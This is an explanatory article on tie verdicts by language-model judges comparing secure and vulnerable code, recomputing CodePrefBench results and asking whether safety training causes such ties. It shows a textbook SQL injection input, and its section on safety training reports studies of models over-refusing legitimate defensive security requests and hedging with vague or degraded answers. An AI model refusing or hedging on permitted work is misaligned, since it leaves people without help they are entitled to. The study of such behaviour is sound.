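# Tied Verdicts from Language-Model Judges on Security Questions, and Whether Safety Training Causes Them

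## What does it mean for a language model to call a security comparison a tie?

A language-model judge is a language model used to evaluate answers or code from people or other models. Researchers often call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Judges often compare two pieces of code to decide which is better. The comparison may be about security, meaning how well the code would hold up against an attacker. The judge usually picks one of the two, but sometimes it returns a tie, a verdict that neither is better than the other.

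The question of whether safety training is linked to such ties comes from one remark in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024). Liu, Nguyen and colleagues had a range of models compare pairs of programs in which one program contained a known security flaw. Most of the models rarely tied, but a few, chiefly Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma 2, often did. In an appendix, they wrote that Gemini's ties could "possibly come from a design intended to enhance model safety", but they did not test the idea. The models date from 2024, and newer ones have long since overtaken them.

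### Why developers use judges

It is often hard to compare two programs by running them. As Liu and colleagues point out, the code may be a fragment, or it may need particular hardware and exact software versions that nobody can work out from the text. Running the code also helps less with security than with correctness, because a program with a vulnerability can behave normally until somebody attacks it.

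The other way is to pay people, as Liu and colleagues did when they hired 18 developers and assigned three to each comparison. Each developer took 7.8 minutes on average, or about 9 minutes for questions about speed or security. The estimated cost was $6.10 per comparison for all three developers at California's minimum wage, and security specialists would cost more. A large judge, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, did the same job for roughly a hundredth of the price.

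In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. Those preferences were between chatbot answers, so the figure is weak evidence about judging security flaws. The method has nevertheless spread to code. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard describe automated programming systems in which a judge ranks candidate repairs before anyone compiles, runs or reviews them. If the judge calls a tie, the system has no winning repair to pass on.

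### How a test produces a tie

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the general form of a judgment as

$$R = P_\theta(X_n, C).$$

Here $X_n$ is the set of $n$ items to evaluate, $C$ is the context (instructions, examples and so on), $P_\theta$ is the model, and $R$ is its output. In pointwise judging, $n = 1$. The judge scores each candidate alone, and the scores are compared afterwards. In pairwise judging, $n = 2$. The judge sees both candidates together and picks the better one.

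The criterion, which is part of $C$, is the quality on which the judge should compare the candidates. When Liu and colleagues left it blank for two judges they had trained, accuracy on security comparisons fell from 95.2% to 82.6% for one and from 91.8% to 73.9% for the other. Without an instruction to compare security, a judge may well choose code for another quality, such as tidiness.

A tie can arise in several ways, one of which is that the prompt offers it as an option. Zheng and colleagues let their pairwise judge name a winner or "declare a tie", and the prompt in *BayesJudge* (2026) still does this, using the letter C for tied candidates. Small differences in wording can change what the letter means. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), one prompt tells the judge to answer D if the two outputs are of equal quality *or* if it cannot decide between them. Anyone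 who sees only a D in the results cannot tell which of the two applied.

A prompt may also forbid ties. Zhao and colleagues accepted only "A is better" or "B is better", and Liu and colleagues asked for a closing sentence of the form "this code is better than that code". A model can still ignore the instruction and write that both candidates are equally bad. Liu and colleagues' scoring program looked for words such as "better" and "neither". It marked a reply undecidable if the reply favoured both or neither, or if no pattern matched, so that label covers stated ties as well as any replies the program could not interpret.

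A forced choice also doesn't guarantee a real preference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared separate scoring with forced choice on the same pairs of answers. When two small OpenAI models scored the answers separately, the average gaps were 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, too small to be statistically significant. When the same models were asked to choose between the answers, they did, but on many of the closest questions their choice was unstable from one run to the next.

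Finally, the researcher may infer a tie that the judge never stated. Judges tend to favour whichever candidate comes first (or, less often, second), so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice, swapping the candidates' positions, and recorded a tie if the winner changed. This order-swap tie records inconsistent verdicts from a judge that chose a winner both times.

Pointwise judging, which scores each answer separately, also produces inferred ties when two scores match. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 and gave equal scores to 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. In 3,662 of these tied pairs, the reference labels rated one answer as better. When GPT-5 saw those 3,662 pairs side by side and was allowed to call a tie, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time. So most of those ties reflected coarse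 scoring by a model that could tell the answers apart.

### A secure–vulnerable pair

A vulnerability, as defined in the *vulnerability* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, is a weakness in a system that a threat source could exploit or trigger. SQL injection is a classic example. Programs use the language SQL to query databases, and a program is open to SQL injection when it builds a query out of text that a stranger typed. Below are two ways to look up an account balance.

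```
# String-joined version
query = "SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE owner = '" + name + "'"
database.run(query)

# Parameterized version
query = "SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE owner = ?"
database.run(query, name)
```

If a visitor types `tom`, both versions return Tom's balance. The results differ if the visitor types `tom' or '1'='1`, a sample input from the *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. In the string-joined version, the quotation mark after `tom` ends the name early. The rest of the text becomes part of the command, as a condition that is always true, so the database returns every balance it holds. In the parameterized version, the command is already fixed when the name arrives, so the database looks for an owner whose name is the entire string and finds no match.

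These two snippets form a secure–vulnerable pair: two versions of the same code, one with a known security flaw and one with that flaw fixed. Liu and colleagues started with 351 Python samples from the CyberSecEval collection that static analyzers had flagged as flawed. A static analyzer examines code without executing it, according to NIST's *static code analyzer* entry; for security work, it looks for known flaw patterns. The team had GPT-4o repair each sample, ran the analyzers again to confirm the repair, and ended up with 207 pairs. GPT-4o also wrote a neutral description of each task so that the wording would not favour either version.

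So "secure" here means only that the analyzer no longer finds the flaw. The non-profit research organisation MITRE explains in *CWE-89*, its catalogue entry for SQL injection, that analyzers can flag input the program has already made harmless and can miss a database command inside an unfamiliar library.

### What the judge might mean

Suppose a judge calls the two balance lookups a tie. It might mean that both are safe. On the code as printed this is wrong, but a small change would make it defensible. Let the lookup go by account number, and let an earlier line turn whatever the visitor typed into a whole number. MITRE gives a repair of just this kind, in which the program still joins strings but no quotation mark can survive the conversion. Neither version would then be open to injection. (The parameterized one would remain the better habit, since it does not depend on somebody remembering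 the conversion.)

Or the judge might mean that both are unsafe. Neither snippet checks whether the visitor has any right to see Tom's balance, so anyone who types `tom` will get it. MITRE raises the same worry about its own repaired example, which might still need to check that the user has permission to read the message. But the judge was asked to compare the two snippets, and the string-joined version is plainly worse because it also allows injection.

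The remaining possibility is that the judge cannot determine which option is more secure, for one of two reasons. The deciding fact may lie outside the snippet, for example in the line that converts the input, in which case a human expert could not tell either. Or the fact may be in the snippet, but the model does not recognise it. A verdict of "tie" does not distinguish these cases, and a written explanation helps only if it reflects how the model reached its verdict.

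How a tie should be scored depends on the pair. For ordinary question answering, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) treats a tie as the desired verdict when two answers have the same substance, and as a loss of resolution when there is a moderate gap in quality between them. Secure–vulnerable pairs are constructed to have such a gap. Liu and colleagues kept only clear good–bad pairs in their benchmark and excluded tied ones as ambiguous, so a tie could never be the correct answer. This is reasonable if the snippet contains everything relevant to the flaw, but if it doesn't, the code may not support such a definite label.

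### Safety training, refusals and hedges

Safety training, or safety tuning, is the part of a model's training meant to stop it from helping with harm. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's earlier method, in which the model learned to judge the user's intent from the request and then either comply in full or refuse. The newer method instead gives each answer in training a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and uses $h \cdot s$ as the reward. A dangerous answer with $s = 0$ gets no reward, however useful it is, while a general answer that leaves out the risky details can still get a substantial one. Yuan and colleagues single out cybersecurity as a field where the earlier method works badly, since the same request may come from an attacker or a defender.

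Over-refusal means refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. A common example, also used in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is the question of how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program written in the Python programming language. Security defenders also encounter over-refusal. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues collected 2,390 requests from a student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them.

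Campbell and colleagues defined refusal broadly. Besides flat denials and polite deflections, they counted what they call degraded assistance, meaning generic guidance that avoids actionable detail. Degraded assistance is close to hedging, which is replying without committing to an answer. On a pairwise question, the natural hedge is a tie. Unlike a judge that refuses, a judge that hedges comments on both candidates but doesn't choose between them.

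A hedge is sound when the available evidence justifies it. For example, a judge that could not see whether the program had already cleaned its input would have some reason to hedge. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors.

A tie on a secure–vulnerable pair has two competing explanations. The judge may be justifiably cautious because the code shown does not settle the matter, or it may have missed the flaw and worded its verdict cautiously. The remark about safety design does not fit neatly under either explanation, because it concerns where the caution came from. Safety training could make a model cautious in the wrong places, just as it can make a model refuse the wrong requests. Proving that safety training caused a tie would therefore not show that the tie was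 right.

The third possibility is that the tie came from the test format rather than from any judgment by the model. One of the judges Zhao and colleagues tested, a small general-purpose Qwen model, gave a verdict in the required form on only about 44% of inputs, and often kept generating text until it reached the length limit. A related model specialised for code gave a valid verdict on about 99%. If every unreadable reply were counted as undecided, the general-purpose model would look extremely cautious. Liu and colleagues checked their case studies for misread replies and found none, which is evidence against a crude parsing error in their results. That check doesn't show how much the wording of the prompt or the order of the candidates contributed.

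## How often did judges call ties in the study that raised the question?

In the 2024 study, two judges left more than half of the security comparisons undecided. Gemma-2-9B, a small, downloadable Google model, left about 95% of pairs undecided, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger commercial model, left about 55%. Three of the 14 off-the-shelf models decided every pair, and another four left one to four pairs undecided. The paper's results table gives these shares only indirectly, and a sentence in the text understates the highest share by half.

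### The benchmark

Liu and colleagues' test set, CodePrefBench, contains 1,364 comparisons under four criteria: correctness, efficiency, security and human preference. The right answers for each criterion come from a different source. For correctness, the team ran both programs on a large collection of tests. For efficiency, they counted the processor instructions each program used on demanding input. For human preference, they used the votes of their hired developers. For the 207 security pairs, they used labels from the static analyzers.

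The security pairs needed neutral task descriptions because some of the original descriptions favored the insecure program. One asked for a "SHA1 hash". SHA-1 is an old method of reducing data to a short fingerprint and is no longer considered safe. The repaired program used its stronger successor, SHA-256. When the prompt included the original description, the language model DeepSeek V2.5 preferred the insecure program, which matched the request.

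The team also removed programmers' comments from the code. In a side experiment, they restored the comments for two judges they had trained, and accuracy on correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for one and from 59.5% to 53.3% for the other. Liu and colleagues suspect that good-looking comments can make faulty code seem better than it is. Accuracy on security hardly changed (95.2% to 95.7%, and 91.8% to 90.3%), so removing the comments probably did not make the security pairs much harder to judge. But the experiment did not include Gemini or Gemma.

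Each judge saw each pair once, with greedy decoding, which means the model always outputs the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) instead of drawing one at random. There was no second run with the programs swapped, so none of the ties in this study can be order-swap ties. A single run also doesn't show how firm a verdict was, so the results can't identify ties that might have become choices under a slightly different prompt.

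### What counted as undecided

The prompt contained the task description, the two programs and the criterion. The judge had to write brief feedback on whether the code met the criterion before concluding that one program was better than the other. Because the feedback was about meeting the criterion rather than comparing the programs, a judge could write that both programs were insecure and still have to name a winner. All the off-the-shelf models received this prompt, so its wording alone cannot explain why some tied and others didn't, though it may have made a tie easier for a model already inclined to give one.

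A stricter output format would have made stated ties impossible. Liu and colleagues considered forcing the replies into a fixed structure that a program can read directly, but decided against it because earlier research suggested that tight format rules can make models perform worse. They stated the rule in the prompt instead and let the models write freely. (Some of the judges they trained themselves work differently. These compare the probabilities of the letters "A" and "B" and take the higher, so they always produce a winner.)

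The scoring program gave stated ties and unreadable replies the same label. A refusal to discuss the code would also have received that label, since a refusal names no winner. The results table reports one combined figure for all three.

Some evidence suggests that most of the undecided responses were stated ties. Liu and colleagues write that Gemini 1.5 Pro "usually draws tied conclusions" on security, and both of the Gemini ties they print are real. The same scoring program found a winner in at least 94% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's replies on the other criteria. If the model's phrasing had kept the program from finding a winner on security, it should have done so on those criteria too.

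Refusals are harder to rule out, because a model might refuse only when the subject is security. For Gemma, at least, no filter in a company's online service could have blocked an answer, because the team ran the model themselves with vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. The number of refusals, if there were any, is unknown.

### How to read the published scores

An undecided response earns half credit, the amount a coin toss would earn on average. Suppose that on the 207 security pairs a judge is right $r$ times, undecided $u$ times and wrong $w$ times. Its published score $S$, in per cent, is then

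$$S = 100 \cdot \frac{r + u/2}{207}.$$

Beside many scores stands a second number with a plus-minus sign, such as 71.3 (±27.3) for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It looks like a margin of error, but it is the part of the score that comes from half credit:

$$h = 100 \cdot \frac{u/2}{207}.$$

So the judge got $S - h$ percent of pairs right, and would have scored $S + h$ if every undecided response had been right. The undecided share is $2h$, twice the printed number. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, that is $2 \times 27.3 = 54.6\%$ of 207 pairs, or 113. It got $71.3 - 27.3 = 44.0\%$ right, or 91 pairs, and the remaining 3 wrong.

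The bracketed numbers in the table are half the undecided share, though the caption calls them "ranges of uncertain responses", which could mean the whole share. Two rows show this. The hired developers have a security score of 59.7 (±37.0), and Liu and colleagues report separately that the developers were unsure about 73.9% of the security pairs, half of which is 37.0%. DeepSeek V2.5's row gives ±0.2, but 0.2% of 207 pairs is less than half a pair, so the number can only be the half credit for a single undecided response.

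The paper misstates this share in its own text. When discussing the low scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma 2, it puts the share of pairs that the models judged equally insecure at "up to 47.3%". That is the bracketed number for Gemma-2-9B, whose true undecided share is twice as large, about 95%. The word "usually" in the paper's appendix fits the doubled figures better, because Gemini 1.5 Pro tied on most pairs if its share was 55% but not if it was 27%. The phrase "equally insecure" is also too narrow, since a reply that both programs were fine would have counted the same way.

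### The counts

The counts below are recomputed from the published percentages with the formulas above. Liu and colleagues did not print them.

| Judge | Published security score | Right | Undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7 (±47.3) | 11 | 196 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.3 (±27.3) | 91 | 113 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 80.8 (±14.8) | about 137 | about 61 | about 9 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.5 (±9.4) | 143 | 39 | 25 |
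| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.0 (±8.2) | 159 | 34 | 14 |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 82.9 (±7.5) | 156 | 31 | 20 |
| Codestral (22B) | 94.0 (±2.7) | 189 | 11 | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 96.6 (±1.0) | 198 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.8 (±0.7) | 201 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.3 (±0.5) | 186 | 2 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 97.3 (±0.2) | 201 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.1 | 203 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 99.0 | 205 | 0 | 2 |
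| Mistral Large 2 | 99.5 | 206 | 0 | 1 |
| Developers (majority of three) | 59.7 (±37.0) | 47 | 153 | 7 |

Whole-number counts of pairs reproduce the published figures exactly in every row except Gemma-2-27B's. Its two percentages don't match any split of 207 pairs, but they would match a split of 206, so perhaps one pair is missing from that run. The error is at most a pair or two.

The 14 models returned about 2,900 verdicts on security, of which about 495, or 17%, were undecided. Gemma-2-9B and Gemini 1.5 Pro together gave 309 of the undecided verdicts, and Google's four models gave 404, more than four fifths.

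Most of the remaining ties came from two small models by the French company Mistral. Mistral-7B left 39 pairs undecided and Mistral Nemo 31, about as many as Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. So Google's models were not the only ones that tied often. Small size alone does not explain the ties either, since Meta's Llama 3 8B is slightly smaller than Gemma-2-9B but left only two pairs undecided. It chose the insecure program 19 times, while Gemma-2-9B never did.

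In the table, the judges that called the most ties picked few wrong winners. When Gemini 1.5 Pro named a winner, it was right 91 times out of 94. Mistral-7B was right in 143 of its 168 decided cases, or 85%. Gemini 1.5 Pro may have named winners only for the easiest pairs, so its record doesn't show that it knew the answer to the other 113. Gemma-2-9B made no mistakes when it named a winner, but it did so only 11 times.

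Giving half credit for ties obscures some of this. Mistral-7B's security score is seven points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro's, although Mistral-7B preferred the vulnerable program 25 times and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so three times. Whether that ranking is fair depends on whether a wrong choice is worse than no choice, and another scoring rule could reverse it. The effect also appears in the paper's overall averages, where Gemini 1.5 Flash scores 74.9 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 70.0. Security accounts for nearly all of that gap, since the two models are within two points of each other on correctness and efficiency.

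The pairs themselves are also unlikely to explain the ties. Mistral Large 2 missed one pair out of 207, Llama 3.1 405B missed two, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed four. All three named a winner every time. The code usually contained enough evidence for these other models of the same year to pick the program that the analyzers had cleared.

With only 207 pairs, chance alone could move a share near 15% by about five points in either direction, so small differences in the table, such as those among Mistral-7B, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Nemo, mean little. The gap between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is too wide for chance to explain.

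But the pairs may be less varied than one would expect from their number. Liu and colleagues mention many similar tasks in which the judge has to spot a risky function such as Python's `exec` or `eval`, both of which run text as code. A judge that tended to tie on one common kind of flaw could produce dozens of ties. The published table does not break the ties down by flaw, so readers cannot tell whether Gemini's 113 were spread across the benchmark or concentrated in a few kinds of code.

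### The developers

The human developers' results are closer to Gemini 1.5 Pro's than to Claude's. Their majority verdict was undecided on 153 of the 207 pairs, a larger share than Gemini's. The secure program won 47 of the 54 pairs where the vote produced a winner.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of specialist knowledge, which may make it hard for general programmers to assess security. The developers do not seem to have been aware of the difficulty, since they reported more confidence in their security verdicts than in their efficiency verdicts, even though they did much better on efficiency. Developers who see no difference between two programs can feel sure that there is none.

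Giving half credit for ties also inflates the developers' score. According to the paper's abstract, the developers left between 15.1% and 40.3% of tasks unsolved, depending on the criterion. The upper figure is for security and is 100 minus the score of 59.7. If a pair counts as solved only when the developers picked the secure program, they failed to solve 160 out of 207, or 77%.

### The same judges on other criteria

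Readers can use the paper's table to check whether judges that tie on security also tie on the other three criteria, because the same models compared programs on all four with the same prompt template and scoring program. Doubling the bracketed numbers gives the share of undecided comparisons, accurate to about a tenth of a point.

| Judge | Correctness | Efficiency | Security | Human preference |
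|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.2% | 3.2% | 94.7% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.0% | 2.8% | 54.6% | 3.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 9.8% | 1.8% | 29.6% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.0% | 0.2% | 18.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.8% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 2.4% | 0.8% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.4% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Developers | 18.8% | 10.6% | 73.9% | – |

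Gemini 1.5 Pro's bracketed figure jumps from ±3.0 on correctness and ±1.4 on efficiency to ±27.3 on security. Both Gemma models show the same pattern, and so do the two small Mistral models, at a lower level. Gemini 1.5 Flash, however, was undecided about as often on correctness as on security, so its security ties need no separate explanation.

Six of the 14 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, went against this pattern and were undecided less often on security than on correctness.

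Gemini 1.5 Pro did not tie more often where it made more errors, either. On correctness, it picked the wrong program in about 38% of cases but named a winner 94% of the time. On security, it was wrong in about 1% of cases and named a winner less than half the time. If it had tied whenever it was likely to be wrong, it should have tied more often on correctness. However, a model may not detect its own errors on correctness, since it can choose a program for a reason that is false. Ties would then depend mostly on whether the model detects a difference between the programs, not on how accurate it is.

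The lack of a definite answer doesn't seem to produce ties either. The human-preference comparisons have the least definite answers in the benchmark, because each program may have its own advantages and the label records only what a few developers preferred. In those comparisons, Gemini 1.5 Pro picked a winner about 97% of the time and Gemma-2-9B about 99%.

The similarity of the programs in each security pair, rather than the subject of security, may have led these judges to call ties. A security pair consists of a program and its repair, which may differ by only a line or two. For human preference, Liu and colleagues instead paired programs whose text differed as much as possible. Close similarity makes a tie more likely on any subject. Separating the two influences would require asking the same judges about similar-looking pairs that differ in some other quality, and CodePrefBench has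 no such set.

The developers' undecided share also rose sharply, from 10.6% on efficiency to 73.9% on security, though they had received no safety training. This is another reason for caution, because ties on this benchmark can evidently rise sharply without such training.

### Later versions and newer models

The paper appeared in October 2024. A version for a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, followed under the title *Do LLMs Understand Code Preference?* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). It describes the same 1,364 comparisons and reports the same best improvement, 28.8%, from the training method. Its abstract still gives the share of tasks that developers left unsolved as roughly 15% to 40%, a range that depends on half credit. The abstract does not mention ties or Gemini.

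Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the tie counts on current models. A rerun would not be difficult, because Liu and colleagues released their evaluation code, with sample commands for several types of model, and keep it exactly as they used it for the paper. The figures above describe models from 2024 and cannot be assumed to hold for their successors.

Later tests have mostly used formats in which a tie cannot appear. The closest to the original study is *TOSSS* (Damie, Ertan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that also shows a model a vulnerable and a repaired version of the same function. The functions come from real C, C++ and Java software, and the flaws come from CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The prompt includes the instruction "Answer ONLY with A or B". When also told to choose the more secure version, Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly in 86.6%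 of the C and C++ pairs and 82.0% of the Java pairs, close to the best of the 14 models tested.

This is some evidence that a newer Google model can tell secure code from vulnerable code when it has to choose, but it doesn't show how often the model would have called a tie if allowed. Mistral Large 2512, a 2025 model, scored 54.8% on C and C++, barely above chance. Because the model had to choose, the score doesn't show whether it misread the code or saw no difference and picked a letter.

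*TOSSS* also helps show how easy the 2024 pairs were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 98.1% on CodePrefBench, but only 79.8% on the C and C++ pairs and 83.0% on the Java pairs in *TOSSS*, where it was again asked for the more secure version. The comparison is rough because the languages differ, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma 2 seem to have produced their ties on unusually easy pairs.

Other work uses reward models, which score each program instead of giving a verdict. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tested dozens of them on about 8,900 comparisons, some about security, and measured how often the better program got the higher score. A reward model cannot write that both programs are unsafe, so this kind of test cannot show whether the behaviour seen in 2024 has persisted.

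The nearest later result for Gemma comes from *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026). It used another set of paired functions and recorded whether a model labelled each version vulnerable. Gemma-2-9B labelled both versions vulnerable in 62.1% of pairs and neither in 24.6%. It labelled only the flawed version vulnerable in 5.9% of pairs and only the repaired one in 6.5%. When it did separate the two versions, it therefore did no better than chance. Gemma 4 12B, a newer and slightly larger Google model, labelled both versions vulnerable in 94.2% of pairs.

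A judge can label both programs vulnerable and still rate one as worse, so two identical labels are not quite a tie. The pattern also appears outside Google's models. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a very small coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, labelled both versions vulnerable in 98.9% of pairs.

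## Do judges call as many ties on other subjects, and how much depends on the test format?

Judges that compare two answers side by side seldom call a tie on everyday subjects. In two large tests, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 called ties in about 4% of comparisons, whereas Gemini 1.5 Pro did so for about 55% of the 2024 security pairs. Tie rates of 40% or more occur elsewhere, but mostly in tests where the researcher infers the tie from two equal scores or two contradictory choices. Liu and colleagues used neither procedure, so those high rates do little to explain their tie rate.

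### How often judges and people see no winner

Search Arena is a website where people put the same question to two web-searching chatbots, then vote for the better answer or rate the two as equally good or equally bad. Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, gave about 5,100 of these comparisons to GPT-4.1, which had to explain its reasoning and then answer A, B or tie. They instructed it to call a tie if both answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information.

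GPT-4.1 called a tie in 4.25% of the comparisons. The human voters picked no winner in about 32%, calling the two equally good in 20.5% and equally bad in 11.4%.

GPT-4.1 rarely called a tie even when the human voters saw no winner. The voters picked a winner in 3,475 comparisons. GPT-4.1 picked the same winner in 2,298 of them and the opposite one in 1,102, which leaves about 75 ties. By subtraction, its other ties, roughly 140, were among the 1,600 or so comparisons where the voters saw no winner, so it still named a winner in about nine out of ten of those.

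A judge that calls few ties therefore doesn't necessarily judge well. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also tried a method that counts the relevant facts in each answer and treats close results as a tie. It contradicted the voters' choice of winner 817 times, fewer than GPT-4.1 did, partly because it picked a winner less often.

People voting on Chatbot Arena, an older site of the same kind, called more ties when the two chatbots were evenly matched. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) analysed votes from the site for pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes each. The median tie rate was 11.4%, and one pair in ten had a rate of 22.9% or more. Where neither chatbot won more than 60% of the decisive votes, the median was 21.1%, though that figure is rough because only six of the 34 pairs in Lee's main analysis were that close. Across all the pairs, the tie rate fell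 as the winning margin grew (correlation −0.575).

The two sites have different chatbots and questions, so their tie rates are not directly comparable. Still, both rates suggest that people call ties far more readily than GPT-4.1 does, and Lee's results suggest that people do so mostly when the answers are similar in quality. The two programs in a security pair may also be similar in overall quality, but the 2024 prompt asked about security, where they differ.

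On the three criteria other than security, Gemini 1.5 Pro's undecided share was close to GPT-4.1's, so Gemini was not unusually prone to ties in general. The tie option can't explain the difference between them on security. GPT-4.1 was allowed to call a tie, while the 2024 prompt told Gemini to name a winner, so GPT-4.1 should have had more ties.

### How separate scores produce ties

The clearest evidence that format matters comes from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. GPT-5 scored answers separately from 0 to 100, and the scores tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. When it judged both answers in each pair together and could reply A, B or tie, it called a tie in only 3.9%.

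(A larger figure, 66.5%, comes from the main part of the same work, which covers 5,000 questions with four answers each. There is no direct comparison for that whole set, so 59.8% is the figure to set against 3.9%.)

There were so many ties partly because GPT-5 used only about 20 of the scale's 101 possible scores. If it gives one answer 85, a slightly better one may also get 85 because the next score it tends to use is 90. GPT-5 may therefore be able to distinguish between answers that it scores the same.

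Coarse scores alone don't explain the ties, though. If GPT-5 had spread its scores evenly and independently over 20 values, two of them would have matched only one time in 20. The ties also arose because its scores depended much more on the question than on the answer. About 74% of the variation in the scores was between questions, and 26% was between answers to the same question. Some questions drew good answers from every model and others drew poor ones, so the answers to any one question tended to get the same few scores.

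Suppose that on a certain question GPT-5 gives 85 to 75% of answers, 90 to 20% and 80 to the remaining 5%. The probability that two answers get the same score is then

$$0.75^2 + 0.20^2 + 0.05^2 \approx 0.61,$$

which is about the rate in the experiment. The percentages here are invented, but they show how little bunching it takes.

A direct comparison avoids the problem because the judge only has to say which answer is better, not by how much. On pairs that tied when scored but not when compared directly, GPT-5's accuracy rose with the gap between the reference labels, from 66.3% when the gap was small to 94.1% when it was large. So the tied scores included some pairs with large differences as well as small ones.

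The ties also did most of the damage to GPT-5's overall result. Among the pairs it decided, its accuracy was 75.2% with separate scores and 81.1% with direct comparison, a modest gap. The work also reports a figure that gives half credit for each tie, as Liu and colleagues did. If $t$ is the share of ties and $a$ is the accuracy on the other pairs, that figure is roughly

$$(1-t)\,a + \frac{t}{2}.$$

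The result is 60.5% for separate scores and 80.6% for direct comparison. If direct comparison had only removed the ties and left $a$ at 75.2%, the result would still have risen to about 74%.

However, 500 of the 7,000 pairs were easy to judge because one answer was deliberately unhelpful. Removing ties also helps only if the choices that replace them are good enough. When the task was to pick the best of four answers with a fixed amount of computing, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5.

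### The 2024 security pairs, scored one at a time

Paul and colleagues included 173 of the original 207 security pairs in their benchmark for reward models. Some reward models output a number directly, with many decimal places, so two programs almost never get the same score. Others write an assessment and state a score in words or digits. These are prone to ties, as GPT-5 is, because a written score usually takes one of a few values.

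The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the better program. The last column covers the 173 pairs from 2024, which are also included in the security column.

| Model | Score | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability | Security | 2024 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (72B) | written | 39.1 | 20.2 | 6.9 | 11.8 | 14.5 | 23.1 |
| R3 (14B) | written | 56.8 | 41.8 | 31.8 | 25.0 | 30.2 | 25.4 |
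| CE-RM (4B) | written | 66.6 | 52.8 | 39.1 | 44.2 | 42.2 | 38.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | direct | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 65.9 |
| Themis-RM (14B) | direct | 92.7 | 86.1 | 94.5 | 87.3 | 95.4 | 96.5 |

Many of the results in the first three rows are below the 50% that guessing would give, probably because equal scores count as failures. Otherwise, LMUnit's 6.9% on memory use would mean that it preferred the worse program about 13 times out of 14, and reversing its verdicts would make it an excellent judge. That equal scores count as failures is an inference from the numbers, but it fits the view of Paul and colleagues that models with written scores suffer from "low-resolution scoring".

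If the inference is right, the published results give a rough idea of how often the scores tied. A model's result would then be $s = (1-t)\,a$, with $t$ and $a$ as before. LMUnit preferred the secure program in 40 of the 173 pairs, so $s$ is 0.231. It would have tied on 77% of the pairs if it was right every time its scores differed ($a = 1$), and on 54% if it was right half of those times ($a = 0.5$).

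So a second group of models probably tied on most of these pairs, this time because of how they express scores. These results don't show a particular problem with security, since LMUnit did worse on memory use and readability than on security, and R3 did worse on readability. The models did poorly on most of the criteria, as one would expect if their scores are too coarse to reflect small differences between programs.

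The way ties are scored can also change a ranking. Gemma-2-9B scored 52.7% on the 2024 security pairs with half credit for ties. If ties had counted as failures, it would have scored about 5%, well below LMUnit. With half credit, LMUnit would have scored between 50% and 62%. Both pairs of numbers are correct, but readers who compare results across the two benchmarks without adjusting for how ties are scored will draw false conclusions.

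A model can identify the secure program in most of these pairs even when it scores each program separately. The Themis-RM models, which Paul and colleagues trained on a large set of code comparisons that included security, preferred the secure program in 86.7% to 96.5% of pairs. The lowest result came from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. General-purpose reward models that output a number directly did much worse, at about 47% to 81%. They had almost no way to tie, so when they failed to detect the flaw, they made a wrong choice instead.

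### Ties from swapping the order

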